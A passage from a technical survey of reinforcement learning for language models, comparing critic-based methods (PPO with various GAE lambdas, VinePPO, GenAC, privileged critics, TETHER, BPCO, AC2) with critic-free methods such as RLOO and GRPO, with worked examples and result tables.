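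The control tasks give less support to the idea that a lambda just below 1 is special. On these tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1, PPO with a lambda of 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with an $\alpha$ of 1.5 at every batch size. Venkatraman and colleagues had found a clear difference between two very similar settings on text puzzles. The puzzle responses were about 30 times as long as the longest control episodes, which leaves more noise for a critic to remove, but Venkatraman and colleagues ran two seeds per setting, while Wei and colleagues ran five.

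## How accurate are value models, and how can they be improved?

How far lambda can safely drop below 1 depends on the critic's errors, which can be large. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested a critic that looked well trained by the usual measure and found that it did barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Several teams have since tried to build better critics. Nearly all the evidence comes from automatic checks of answers. Two of the experiments below used a language model as judge, and none of the main comparisons used a reward model fitted to human preferences.

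### Why an unfinished response is hard to score

A critic has to assess whether the reasoning so far is sound and predict what this particular policy will do next. Assessing the reasoning can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that in Sudoku, a critic must determine whether a partly filled grid still has a valid completion. The right prediction also depends on the policy's skill, since a strong model may finish a half-written proof that a weak one would get wrong.

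Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, gave GPT-5 partial solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it to estimate that model's chance of success. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt also stated the model's size and average pass rate. A much smaller critic trained on the model's actual results had an error of 0.051, so general ability evidently doesn't make up for a lack of information about the policy being evaluated.

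The policy also changes with every update, so the critic is always a little out of date. *VC-PPO* pretrained its critic on responses from one fixed policy. *S3AC* (2026) compares this with pretraining on responses from several policies of different strengths. The critic pretrained on several policies was more accurate early in reinforcement learning and led to a better final policy, although the single-policy critic gradually caught up in accuracy.

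An ordinary critic also has to predict a value in a single pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it outputs the value, however hard the question. Shan and colleagues cite a proof that, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, some decision problems have values that no such network of reasonable size can compute in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The proof uses specially constructed problems and doesn't show that the limit applies to ordinary mathematics solutions.

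Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They froze the policy to keep the target fixed and trained one-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were about as inaccurate as the small ones, and the error varied widely between seeds.

### What explained variance leaves out

Explained variance is the easiest measure of a critic to compute, because training already produces the scores and predictions it needs. At lambda 1, it is also the share of the score's variance that the critic removes from the advantage. It has no lower limit. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports −39 in one set of runs, which means that subtracting the critic's prediction made the variance 40 times as large. Increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance to 0.11.

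A high explained variance can still be misleading. In the earlier example, half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%. A critic that outputs the prompt's pass rate at every prefix explains 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25, or 64%. But its prediction never changes within a response, so every TD residual except the last is zero. It is a good baseline at lambda 1, but at lambda 0 only the last token gets credit.

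Real critics can behave much like this early in a response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a test of how often a critic rated a prefix from a correct response above one from an incorrect response, using 1,024 responses to 128 problems. Random scoring would achieve 50%.

| Prefix length, in tokens | Correct ranking, across all problems | Correct ranking, within one problem | Share of variation in predictions due to the problem |
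|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 95.8% | 52.6% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 96.7% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| 4,096 | 97.6% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

The critic's predictions distinguished hard problems from easy ones almost at once, but took thousands of tokens to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This delay may not be a flaw in the critic, because the outcome may still be undecided after 256 tokens, and then even an exact critic couldn't reliably rank two attempts.

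Explained variance also depends on the choice of target. Qi and colleagues measured it against targets computed with a lambda of 0.99, and it quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. Those targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to reproduce whether or not they are right. Explained variance was more realistic when measured against the final scores.

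Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic that is 0.3 too low at every prefix scores the same as one without that error. But when lambda is below 1, such an error affects when the policy stops writing.

### Comparing predictions with sampled continuations

Researchers can estimate a prefix's true value by letting the policy finish it many times and averaging the scores. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model during PPO training on competition mathematics.

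Kazemnejad and colleagues took the critic's explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, as a sign of adequate training. Yet the critic often rated hopeless prefixes as promising, and vice versa. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to about 65%. Errors also grew towards the end of the response, where the outcome should be easier to predict. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised openings, which resemble the training data, and predicted poorly on the more varied text that follows. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, found the same rise in error in a PPO critic for a newer model.

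A value model with a small average error can still give poor advantage estimates, because the policy update depends on differences between possible continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value model ranked the step with the highest sampled value first. Its accuracy stayed near the chance level of 20% for most of training and improved only slightly.

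In such rankings, confusing steps worth 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as confusing steps worth 0.9 and 0.1. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so many of these five-way choices were probably near ties. If so, sampling noise would often determine which step counts as the best, and even an exact critic would score below 100%.

GAE adds up changes in the critic's predictions, so the most relevant test for bootstrapping is whether those changes match changes in the true value. Liang and colleagues compared the two from one reasoning step to the next, again with 256 continuations per prefix. For the ordinary PPO critic, the correlation was near zero in steps that analysed the problem or carried out a plan, which together made up about 90% of the sample. Such a critic can still reduce noise as a baseline, but its TD residuals carry almost no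 information about which steps helped.

### Replacing the critic with samples

VinePPO turns this test into a training method. It divides each response into reasoning steps, samples nine continuations from every boundary between steps and uses their average score as the value there. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and all its tokens share that advantage. The estimate is unbiased with any number of continuations because each one is sampled from the policy, and adding more only reduces the noise. At a 50% pass rate, the difference between two averages of nine has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a single outcome.

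Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics. They checked answers automatically and set a limit of 1,024 tokens. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model size and type of mathematics. On competition mathematics, it reached PPO's best accuracy in far fewer updates than PPO, but each update was slower.

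| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reported reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The time comparison used the same hardware for both methods, so the gain isn't simply due to using more computation. For the smaller model, however, the average update times imply a 1.9-fold saving instead of a 3.0-fold one.

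Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to more accurate values, but VinePPO's lower effective lambda may matter as much. They searched lambdas from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and chose 1, so PPO's critic was only a baseline. VinePPO uses the difference between successive values as the advantage, which amounts to GAE at lambda 0 with each reasoning step as an action. The text the policy wrote after a step therefore adds no noise to that step's advantage. PPO's critic was too inaccurate for PPO to use lambda 0 safely, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each change.

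The number of extra tokens the method must generate grows roughly with the square of the response length, because a response that is twice as long has twice as many boundaries and, on average, twice as much text left to write from each. With 50-token steps and nine continuations per boundary, a 1,000-token response needs about 90,000 extra tokens, and a 10,000-token response needs about 9 million.

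### A critic that reasons before it scores

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), published by Shan and colleagues in April 2026, uses a critic that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning before giving the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic does this after every passage of the response, or about every 120 tokens. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and a running average of the policy's pass rate.

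The critic first learns to imitate GPT-5's reasoning about such prompts, and then trains by reinforcement learning. For a prediction $\hat v$ and a final score $R$ of 0 or 1, its reward is

$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2.$$

This reward is highest on average when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success. The imitation stage mainly keeps the length of the reasoning steady. Without this stage, the critic's mean squared error was 0.056 instead of 0.051.

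Unlike the one-pass critics, reasoning critics became more accurate with size and varied less between seeds. They were also better at picking the best of several continuations:

| Number of candidates | Chance | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

On problems like those in training, reasoning reduced the mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053. The true percentage reduction is probably larger, because each reference value came from only 16 continuations, and the sampling noise adds as much as 0.016 to both figures. On AIME 2024, a contest outside the training data, the error fell from 0.052 to 0.025.

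The policy gained less. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 updates with each method, and GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Over three runs, VC-PPO averaged 50.9%, and its best run reached 51.2%, but GenAC had only one run. Most of GenAC's lead came from two of the six benchmarks.

The methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that each GenAC update takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update, and that the full run, including the critic's preparation, takes about 4.5 times as much as GRPO. They expect less frequent predictions to reduce the computation needed. A fairer test would let GRPO use the same amount of computation as GenAC, through larger batches or longer training.

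GenAC also used a lambda of 1, so any gain came from a better baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the critic's prediction is 0.6 for a correct partial solution and falls to 0.1 when the policy wrongly rejects a valid answer. If the response then fails, lambda 1 gives the faulty step an advantage of −0.6, but it also gives the correct steps before it negative advantages, because the final score of 0 is below the critic's predictions. Lambda 0 would give the faulty step −0.5 and a correct step that left the prediction unchanged 0. At lambda 1, only averaging over many responses separates the faulty step from the correct ones, even though the critic's prediction dropped at the mistake.

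### Giving the critic hidden information

Developers discard the critic after training, so they can give it information that the policy never gets. In August 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI applied this idea to language models under the name "privileged value functions". For mathematics, this information could be the reference answer, so that the critic only has to estimate whether the partial solution is heading towards that answer.

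When lambda is 1, giving the critic information hidden from the policy leaves the expected gradient unchanged if, given the prefix, that information is statistically independent of the next token the policy picks. The critic's prediction then has the same distribution whichever token the policy picks, so it cancels out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. A reference answer and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition. The response's own later tokens and its score do not, and a critic that saw the score could reduce every advantage to 0.

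*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) studies policies outside language models that observe only part of their situation. It proves that an exact critic given extra information during training yields the same policy gradient as an exact critic without it. A learned critic is not exact, so it can still introduce bias when lambda is below 1.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of automatically checked task, using a privileged critic that received extra information. On the Reasoning Gym puzzles, the critic received the answer. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's inputs or outputs, it received three other responses to the prompt with their scores. In Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn, it received the solved grid. Training with the privileged critic produced the highest reward in every setting. Training with an ordinary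 critic produced higher reward than using the group average on Reasoning Gym, but slightly lower reward on CodeIO and much lower reward in Sudoku.

Lambda was 1 in all these runs, so the improvement came entirely from a less noisy gradient. Both critics used the same amount of hardware, so the comparison between them is fair. The group-average runs used less hardware, with two to four eight-GPU machines compared with four to six for the runs with a critic.

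Liang and colleagues found that the kind of hidden information matters. Their method, πPPO, gives the critic one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt, labelled as such. If the other responses are all correct or all incorrect, the critic gets two of them, plus the reference answer if they are incorrect. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, again at lambda 1. The table shows average accuracy on five contest benchmarks.

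| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| DAPO, the best method without a critic | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| πPPO | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| πPPO without the labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| πPPO with two responses of the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| πPPO with only the reference answer | 45.6% | 48.5% |

The contrast between a success and a failure helped the critic much more than the answer alone. For the smaller model, explained variance rose from 0.446 to 0.692, so the variance of the advantages fell by 44%. If gradient noise falls in proportion, this has about the same effect as using 1.8 times as many responses per update. The critic also judged individual steps better, but the correlation between predicted and sampled changes reached only about 0.2, which is still weak support for a low lambda.

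Extra responses and a reference answer help a real critic because it can't work out the solution, or the policy's typical mistakes, from the prefix alone. An exact critic would need neither, because the reference answer follows from the prompt and a fixed policy samples its responses independently. Once the prompt and prefix are known, the other responses contain no further information about how this one will end. This contradicts Liang and colleagues' argument that the extra responses reduce uncertainty about the outcome that the prefix leaves open.

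This may explain why hidden information also makes small critics more useful. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy, but not as well as a full-size critic, and proposes combining several small critics. With πPPO, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached 47.8% using a single 0.6-billion-parameter critic, which was better than PPO with a full-size critic. πPPO needs no extra responses from the policy, but its critic processes two more responses for each one it scores, so two methods that generate the same number of responses may use different amounts of computation.

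### Mixing the critic with a group average

Early in training, a critic may be a worse baseline than the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, mixes the two:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,B + \rho\,V(s_t).$$

Here $B$ is the average score of the other responses in the group, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The program chooses $\rho$ by least squares so that the mixture best predicts the final scores. The weight starts at 0 and changes gradually as new batches come in. The program computes a batch's advantages before using that batch to update $\rho$, because a weight fitted to a response's own score would break the condition for an unbiased baseline.

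Averaging helps when the two predictions make different mistakes. Suppose a prompt has a 50% pass rate and the group has four responses. The average of the other three then has a mean squared error of 0.083 as an estimate of the prompt's value. If the critic's error is 0.05 and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight on the critic is

$$\rho = \frac{0.083}{0.083 + 0.05} \approx 0.63,$$

and the mixture's error is 0.031, lower than either alone. Venkatraman and colleagues contrast this with EVPO, a method that switches entirely to the critic when its explained variance is positive and otherwise uses the group average.

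TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group average, it did better on Reasoning Gym and a set of formal mathematics proofs, and about equally well on CodeIO. On Sudoku, it closed much, but not all, of the gap between the ordinary critic and the group average. Lambda was again 1, and the runs with a critic again used more hardware.

Sudoku also had the highest final $\rho$, although the ordinary critic performed worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues think that in the runs that relied on the critic alone, a poor critic held back the policy's early learning and the policy never recovered. That doesn't explain why TETHER, which starts from the group average, still fell short. One possible reason is that TETHER applies a single weight to the whole response. A nearly full grid is much easier to judge than an almost empty one, so a weight that suits the late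 moves may give the critic too much influence over the early ones. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest fitting separate weights for different parts of the response, but have not tested this.

### Repairing the ordinary critic

Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), which Qi and colleagues published in August 2026, shows how much an ordinary one-pass critic can gain from better training. In a test on 1,460 problems, they added changes one at a time, including the full-return targets and the length rule described earlier. The other changes are less closely tied to lambda.

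PPO's clipping rule limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before clipping takes effect, while a probability of 0.001 can rise by only 0.0002. Qi and colleagues replaced this rule with one that limits the absolute change in probability. In their test, PPO's reward collapsed even at lambda 1, and the new rule prevented this.

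Another change is the limit that made a lambda of 0.99 workable in that test. It keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible scores. If $z$ is the network's raw output and scores run from 0 to 1, the prediction is

$$V = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan z,$$

so a raw output of 0 gives 0.5, an output of 1 gives 0.75, and no output can give a prediction outside the range.

BPCO also doesn't normalise the advantages, because once the policy is nearly perfect and the advantages are tiny, normalisation amplifies the critic's errors. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better.

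Finally, the critic can receive the reference answer. This sped up learning on the small set of problems, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting.

Qi and colleagues then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 problems. BPCO outperformed both a variant of GRPO and a strong critic-based method that already used *VC-PPO*'s separate lambdas and *VAPO*'s length rule. Removing the limit on predictions slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Restoring normalisation made only a modest difference. On this larger set, the reference answer improved accuracy as well as speed. Official solutions helped a little, although they were available for only 7,300 problems.

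In tests on two 30-billion-parameter models, BPCO beat the GRPO variant on one and matched it on the other. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, using a language model to score each response against a list of criteria. BPCO learned faster than the GRPO variant, which eventually caught up. Showing the critic the criteria raised its explained variance but not the policy's reward, so a more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy.

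BPCO and the critic-based method it beat both use a lambda below 1, so more bootstrapping can't explain BPCO's better results. The two methods differ only in the limit on predictions and the normalisation. The comparison with the GRPO variant is harder to interpret because BPCO bootstraps, has a separate baseline for each prefix and samples one response per prompt instead of 16, so each update covers 16 times as many prompts. All methods used the same number of responses, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't account for the computation and memory the critic needs.

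### Bootstrapping only where the critic is accurate

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) classifies GenAC, *Le Critique* and BPCO as methods with a lambda at or near 1. BPCO's lambda is in that range, but the method's length rule still makes the advantages of early tokens depend mostly on the critic's later predictions.

Their own method, AC2, sets lambda to 0, but only on problems where the critic has proved accurate. The policy restarts from a random point in an earlier response and writes 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic predicts the final score from the end of each continuation, and the advantage is that prediction minus the group's average. The policy doesn't have to finish the response, because AC2 doesn't need the actual final score.

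A problem qualifies for stopping early when the critic's recent errors are small, both overall and on that problem, and the policy has solved it at least once. On all other problems, the policy writes to the end and AC2 uses the real scores, which corresponds to lambda = 1. The policy also writes to the end on a quarter of the qualifying problems, to check that the critic is still accurate. The critic can read an earlier successful solution when one is available.

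Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on olympiad proofs, with a language model as judge. GRPO's best score on a separate set of proofs was 18.5%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text and eventually reached 20.6%. This is the clearest case so far of a gain from bootstrapping. Wen and colleagues compared the methods by computation as well as by number of updates. Their measure of computation covers only text generation, but it closely tracked total GPU time in their main run.

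Selecting problems individually was essential. In a variant that relied on the critic for every problem once the critic's overall error was low, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten updates. A matching run that kept the check on each problem reached 15.3%, although only 18% of its problems qualified at that point. The critic's error on a problem is known only after the policy has finished several responses to it, so AC2 has to return to the same problems repeatedly. Wen and colleagues have not yet adapted it to training that uses each problem once.

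## When is one score for the whole response enough?

A developer can also drop the critic instead of improving it. When gamma and lambda are 1 and the only reward is a final score $R$, GAE reduces to $R - V(s_t)$, and the critic is only a baseline. Methods without a critic replace $V(s_t)$ with a single number $b$ for the whole response, so every token gets the same advantage, $R - b$. These methods never bootstrap, so critic error can't bias them, but their baseline doesn't depend on what the policy has written so far.

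### RLOO and GRPO

The two best-known methods of this kind sample a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and compare their scores. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) builds on REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, and compares each response with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The policy samples the other responses independently, so their average is a valid baseline for response $i$ and the gradient estimate is unbiased. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response's own score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

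$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}.$$

It then normally applies PPO's clipped update. Suppose an automatic check gives four responses to one problem the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1:

| Response | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
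| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

(Sample code in Lambert's slides would put ±0.87 in the last column, because it computes the standard deviation with $K-1$ in place of $K$.)

Including a response's own score in the average looks like a source of bias, because the baseline then depends on the response. But the group average is $\bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}R_i + \frac{K-1}{K}b_i$, where $b_i$ is the average of the others, and therefore

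$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

In the table, 0.5 is three quarters of 0.67. Every advantage in every group shrinks by the same factor, so the expected gradient keeps its direction but is 25% smaller with four responses, or 6% smaller with 16. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for that. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore call the bias not too problematic. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation removes this factor. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardising RLOO's advantages gives exactly GRPO's.

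A group baseline also suits reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. RLOO and GRPO use only the differences between scores for the same prompt, while a critic would first have to learn each prompt's offset.

### What GRPO's normalisations change

Dividing by the standard deviation is less innocent than the rescaling above, because the divisor differs between prompts. These are the advantages in a group of 16 responses with pass-or-fail scores:

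| Passes in the group | Pass, undivided | Failure, undivided | Pass, divided | Failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The division roughly quadruples the advantages for a very hard or very easy prompt and only doubles them for one of medium difficulty. For very large groups, the gradient for a prompt with pass rate $p$ becomes

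$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The policy no longer maximises its average pass rate. An improvement from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

Whether this is a fault depends on the prompts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to the constant factor. But Lambert points out that leaving it out gives less weight to prompts on which only a few responses succeed, and those rare successes may carry the most useful signal.

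Dividing by the group's standard deviation is harder to defend with a reward model. If four responses score 2.00, 2.02, 1.98 and 2.00, the differences are probably reward-model error, yet the second response gets a normalised advantage of 1.41. In a group with scores of 4, 0, 1 and 3, the best response gets only 1.26. Wei and colleagues had this problem in simulated control tasks with continuous scores, where the standard deviations of groups could differ by orders of magnitude, and they left the division out of their main comparisons on those tasks.

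If all responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing. At a pass rate of 90%, this happens to 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. Without a small constant in the advantage's denominator, the program would also divide 0 by 0, which Lambert lists among the silent bugs. Groups with equal scores contribute nothing in RLOO either. RLOO's expected gradient is still correct because groups with mixed scores make up for them, but the computation used to generate them is wasted.

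GRPO's original loss also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a failed 2,000-token response is then penalised a tenth as much as each token in a failed 200-token response, so training does less to discourage long failures. Dr. GRPO drops this division too.

These choices may matter less in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, expects only a modest difference between RLOO and GRPO at reasonable group sizes. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), whose experiments did not involve training on human preferences, found that RLOO performed much better than GRPO. But removing GRPO's two divisions brought no clear gain, and the paper attributes RLOO's better performance to training only on fresh responses, whereas GRPO took several steps on older ones.

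### The argument of "Back to Basics"

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), the main study of these methods with human-preference rewards, argues that RLHF needs neither a critic nor most of the rest of PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF starts from a different kind of policy than the ones actor-critic methods were developed for. Those policies begin with random parameters, and their gradients are very noisy. A language model in RLHF has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and it gives most of the probability at each step to a few tokens. In the Llama model they examined, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90%. They infer that variance is already low, so bootstrapping adds bias for an unnecessary reduction in noise.

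To test this, they trained Llama 7B with PPO on HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, at lambdas of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Each increase in lambda, up to 1, gave a higher reward during training. They also found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing the clipping did no harm.

They then compared complete methods on two datasets, with GPT-4 as judge. They compared each method's outputs with the reference summaries on TL;DR, the Reddit dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had used, and with the answers that people had preferred on HH. The table gives win rates in per cent.

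| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient (lambda 1, no clipping) | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of all scores | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

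Replacing PPO with the vanilla policy gradient raised the win rate by 3 to 20 points. Then replacing the critic with a moving average, which doesn't depend on the prompt, raised it by up to 3 more, so the critic evidently helped very little as a baseline. RLOO with four responses per prompt added another 6 to 9 points, but it also used more responses over the same number of training steps, so the better baseline may not explain the whole gain.

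Ahmadian and colleagues also conclude that modelling unfinished responses is unnecessary in RLHF. The comparison between the vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE supports this only for the critic they used. With a purely terminal reward, the two methods have the same expected gradient and differ only in their baselines. In RLHF they also treat the drift penalty differently. The vanilla policy gradient counts against each token only the penalties from that token onward, while REINFORCE and RLOO count the whole response's penalties against every token. Including the earlier penalties adds noise but no bias, and REINFORCE still did slightly better than the vanilla policy gradient.

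### How well the argument has held up

A strong starting policy is probably only part of the explanation. Measured at the network's output scores, $g_t$ has an expected squared size of $1 - \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)^2$. This is nearly 1 for a policy that picks at random from 32,000 tokens, and at most 0.64 for one whose most likely token has a probability of 60% on average. The more concentrated policy therefore has at least a third less noise from this source.

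Response length may matter more. The Llama models trained by reinforcement learning on HH averaged 17 to 61 tokens per answer. Gradient noise grows with length, so an equally confident policy that writes 10,000 tokens would have far noisier gradients.

The argument is also about the policy, but the bias comes from the critic. In the Llama experiment, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When lambda is below 1, a critic that underrates unfinished text favours stopping early, which may be why PPO's answers were shorter. If so, the 20-point gap on Llama is the result of one badly fitted critic.

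Other results with preference rewards suggest that PPO can do better than it did in this comparison. Huang and colleagues trained PPO on the same Reddit summaries. Their best model, which was the same size and used a lambda of 0.95, had a win rate close to RLOO's 77.9%, though with a different judge. Zhong and colleagues later improved PPO on chat by giving it token-level rewards, which is evidence against the view that unfinished responses don't matter.

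The ranking itself has support from a much larger benchmark. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned 17 algorithms on the same two datasets, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and more than 3,500 training runs. They measured win rates against the supervised model, using a 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
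| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

With 200 prompts per comparison, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points, so PPO's deficit is clear for summaries but less certain for chat. The judge was only 70% accurate, which adds doubt. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, drift penalty and sampling temperature, but not lambda. Their results therefore confirm that simple methods do well in RLHF, but do not show whether bootstrapping causes PPO's deficit.

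Work with automatic checks supports part of the argument. Hu and colleagues and *DeepSeek-R1* both found that a lambda of 1 worked better than 0.95. But Yuan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found that values below 1 worked better once the critic was better trained, and their policies also started from pretrained models. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that bootstrapping from a poor critic does more harm than good, especially on short responses. Nobody has repeated the lambda comparison on human preferences with the critics of 2026.

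### The objection to equal credit

The usual criticism of RLOO and GRPO is that they give one score to a whole response, which may contain both good and bad steps. If a correct solution includes an error that the policy later corrected, training makes the error more likely along with the rest of the solution. Training also makes sound steps less likely when a solution fails because of a single error near the end. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as treating all positions as equally responsible for the outcome, and Yang and colleagues call it a central limitation of GRPO.

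The complaint is correct about individual responses, but the gradient is still right on average. Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy is equally likely to take a sound step, after which 60% of responses pass, or a faulty one, after which 20% pass. The overall pass rate is 40%, and we use that as the baseline. In 100 responses, we would expect:

| Step taken | Passes (advantage 0.6) | Failures (advantage −0.4) | Average advantage |
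|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Faulty | 10 | 40 | −0.2 |

Ten responses reward the faulty step and 20 punish the sound one. The averages are nevertheless exactly the true advantages. In general, for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid s_t, a_t] = A(s_t, a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - b\big].$$

The term in brackets is the same for every token the policy could choose at $s_t$, so it cancels in the expected gradient. Giving every token equal credit therefore adds noise without adding bias. GRPO does introduce bias when it divides by length, which changes the weights from response to response, and by standard deviation, which changes them from prompt to prompt.

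However, averaging out the noise can take many responses. If one step has a 51% pass rate and another has 50%, it takes about 20,000 responses with each step for the difference to be twice its standard error. Real training needs fewer for any one prompt, because similar steps recur across problems and the network generalises. But a long response contains many steps with effects this small.

The baseline also gets worse as the response goes on. Suppose a prompt has a 50% pass rate, and a response has nearly solved the problem, so that 95% of its continuations pass. With a baseline of 0.5, the remaining tokens in those 95% all get an advantage of 0.5, whatever they contribute. The average squared advantage is 0.25, the same as at the first token. An exact critic would predict 0.95, and the average squared advantage would be about 0.05. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a critic's value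 for the prompt equals the expected group baseline, and that the two differ only once the response begins. Their TETHER method combines them for this reason.

Using a critic at lambda 1 doesn't fix the original problem, though. In the four-token response from earlier, the second token lowered the predicted chance of passing but still had an advantage of 0.4 at lambda 1. A group baseline of 0.5 would have given it 0.5. As long as the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, PPO at lambda 1 never gives a negative advantage to any token in a response that passes. The advantages differ from token to token, but they mostly reflect how surprising the final result was at each point. To penalise the mistake in that response, an algorithm has to use values for later prefixes, either from a critic with a lower lambda or from extra samples, as VinePPO does.

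At lambda 1, then, choosing between PPO and GRPO means choosing between two baselines. The results are mixed, as one would expect if critics vary in quality. *DeepSeek-R1* found PPO close to GRPO but not ahead. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Logic-RL, a project that also used automatic checks, found PPO significantly better in both accuracy and reward.

### What each approach costs

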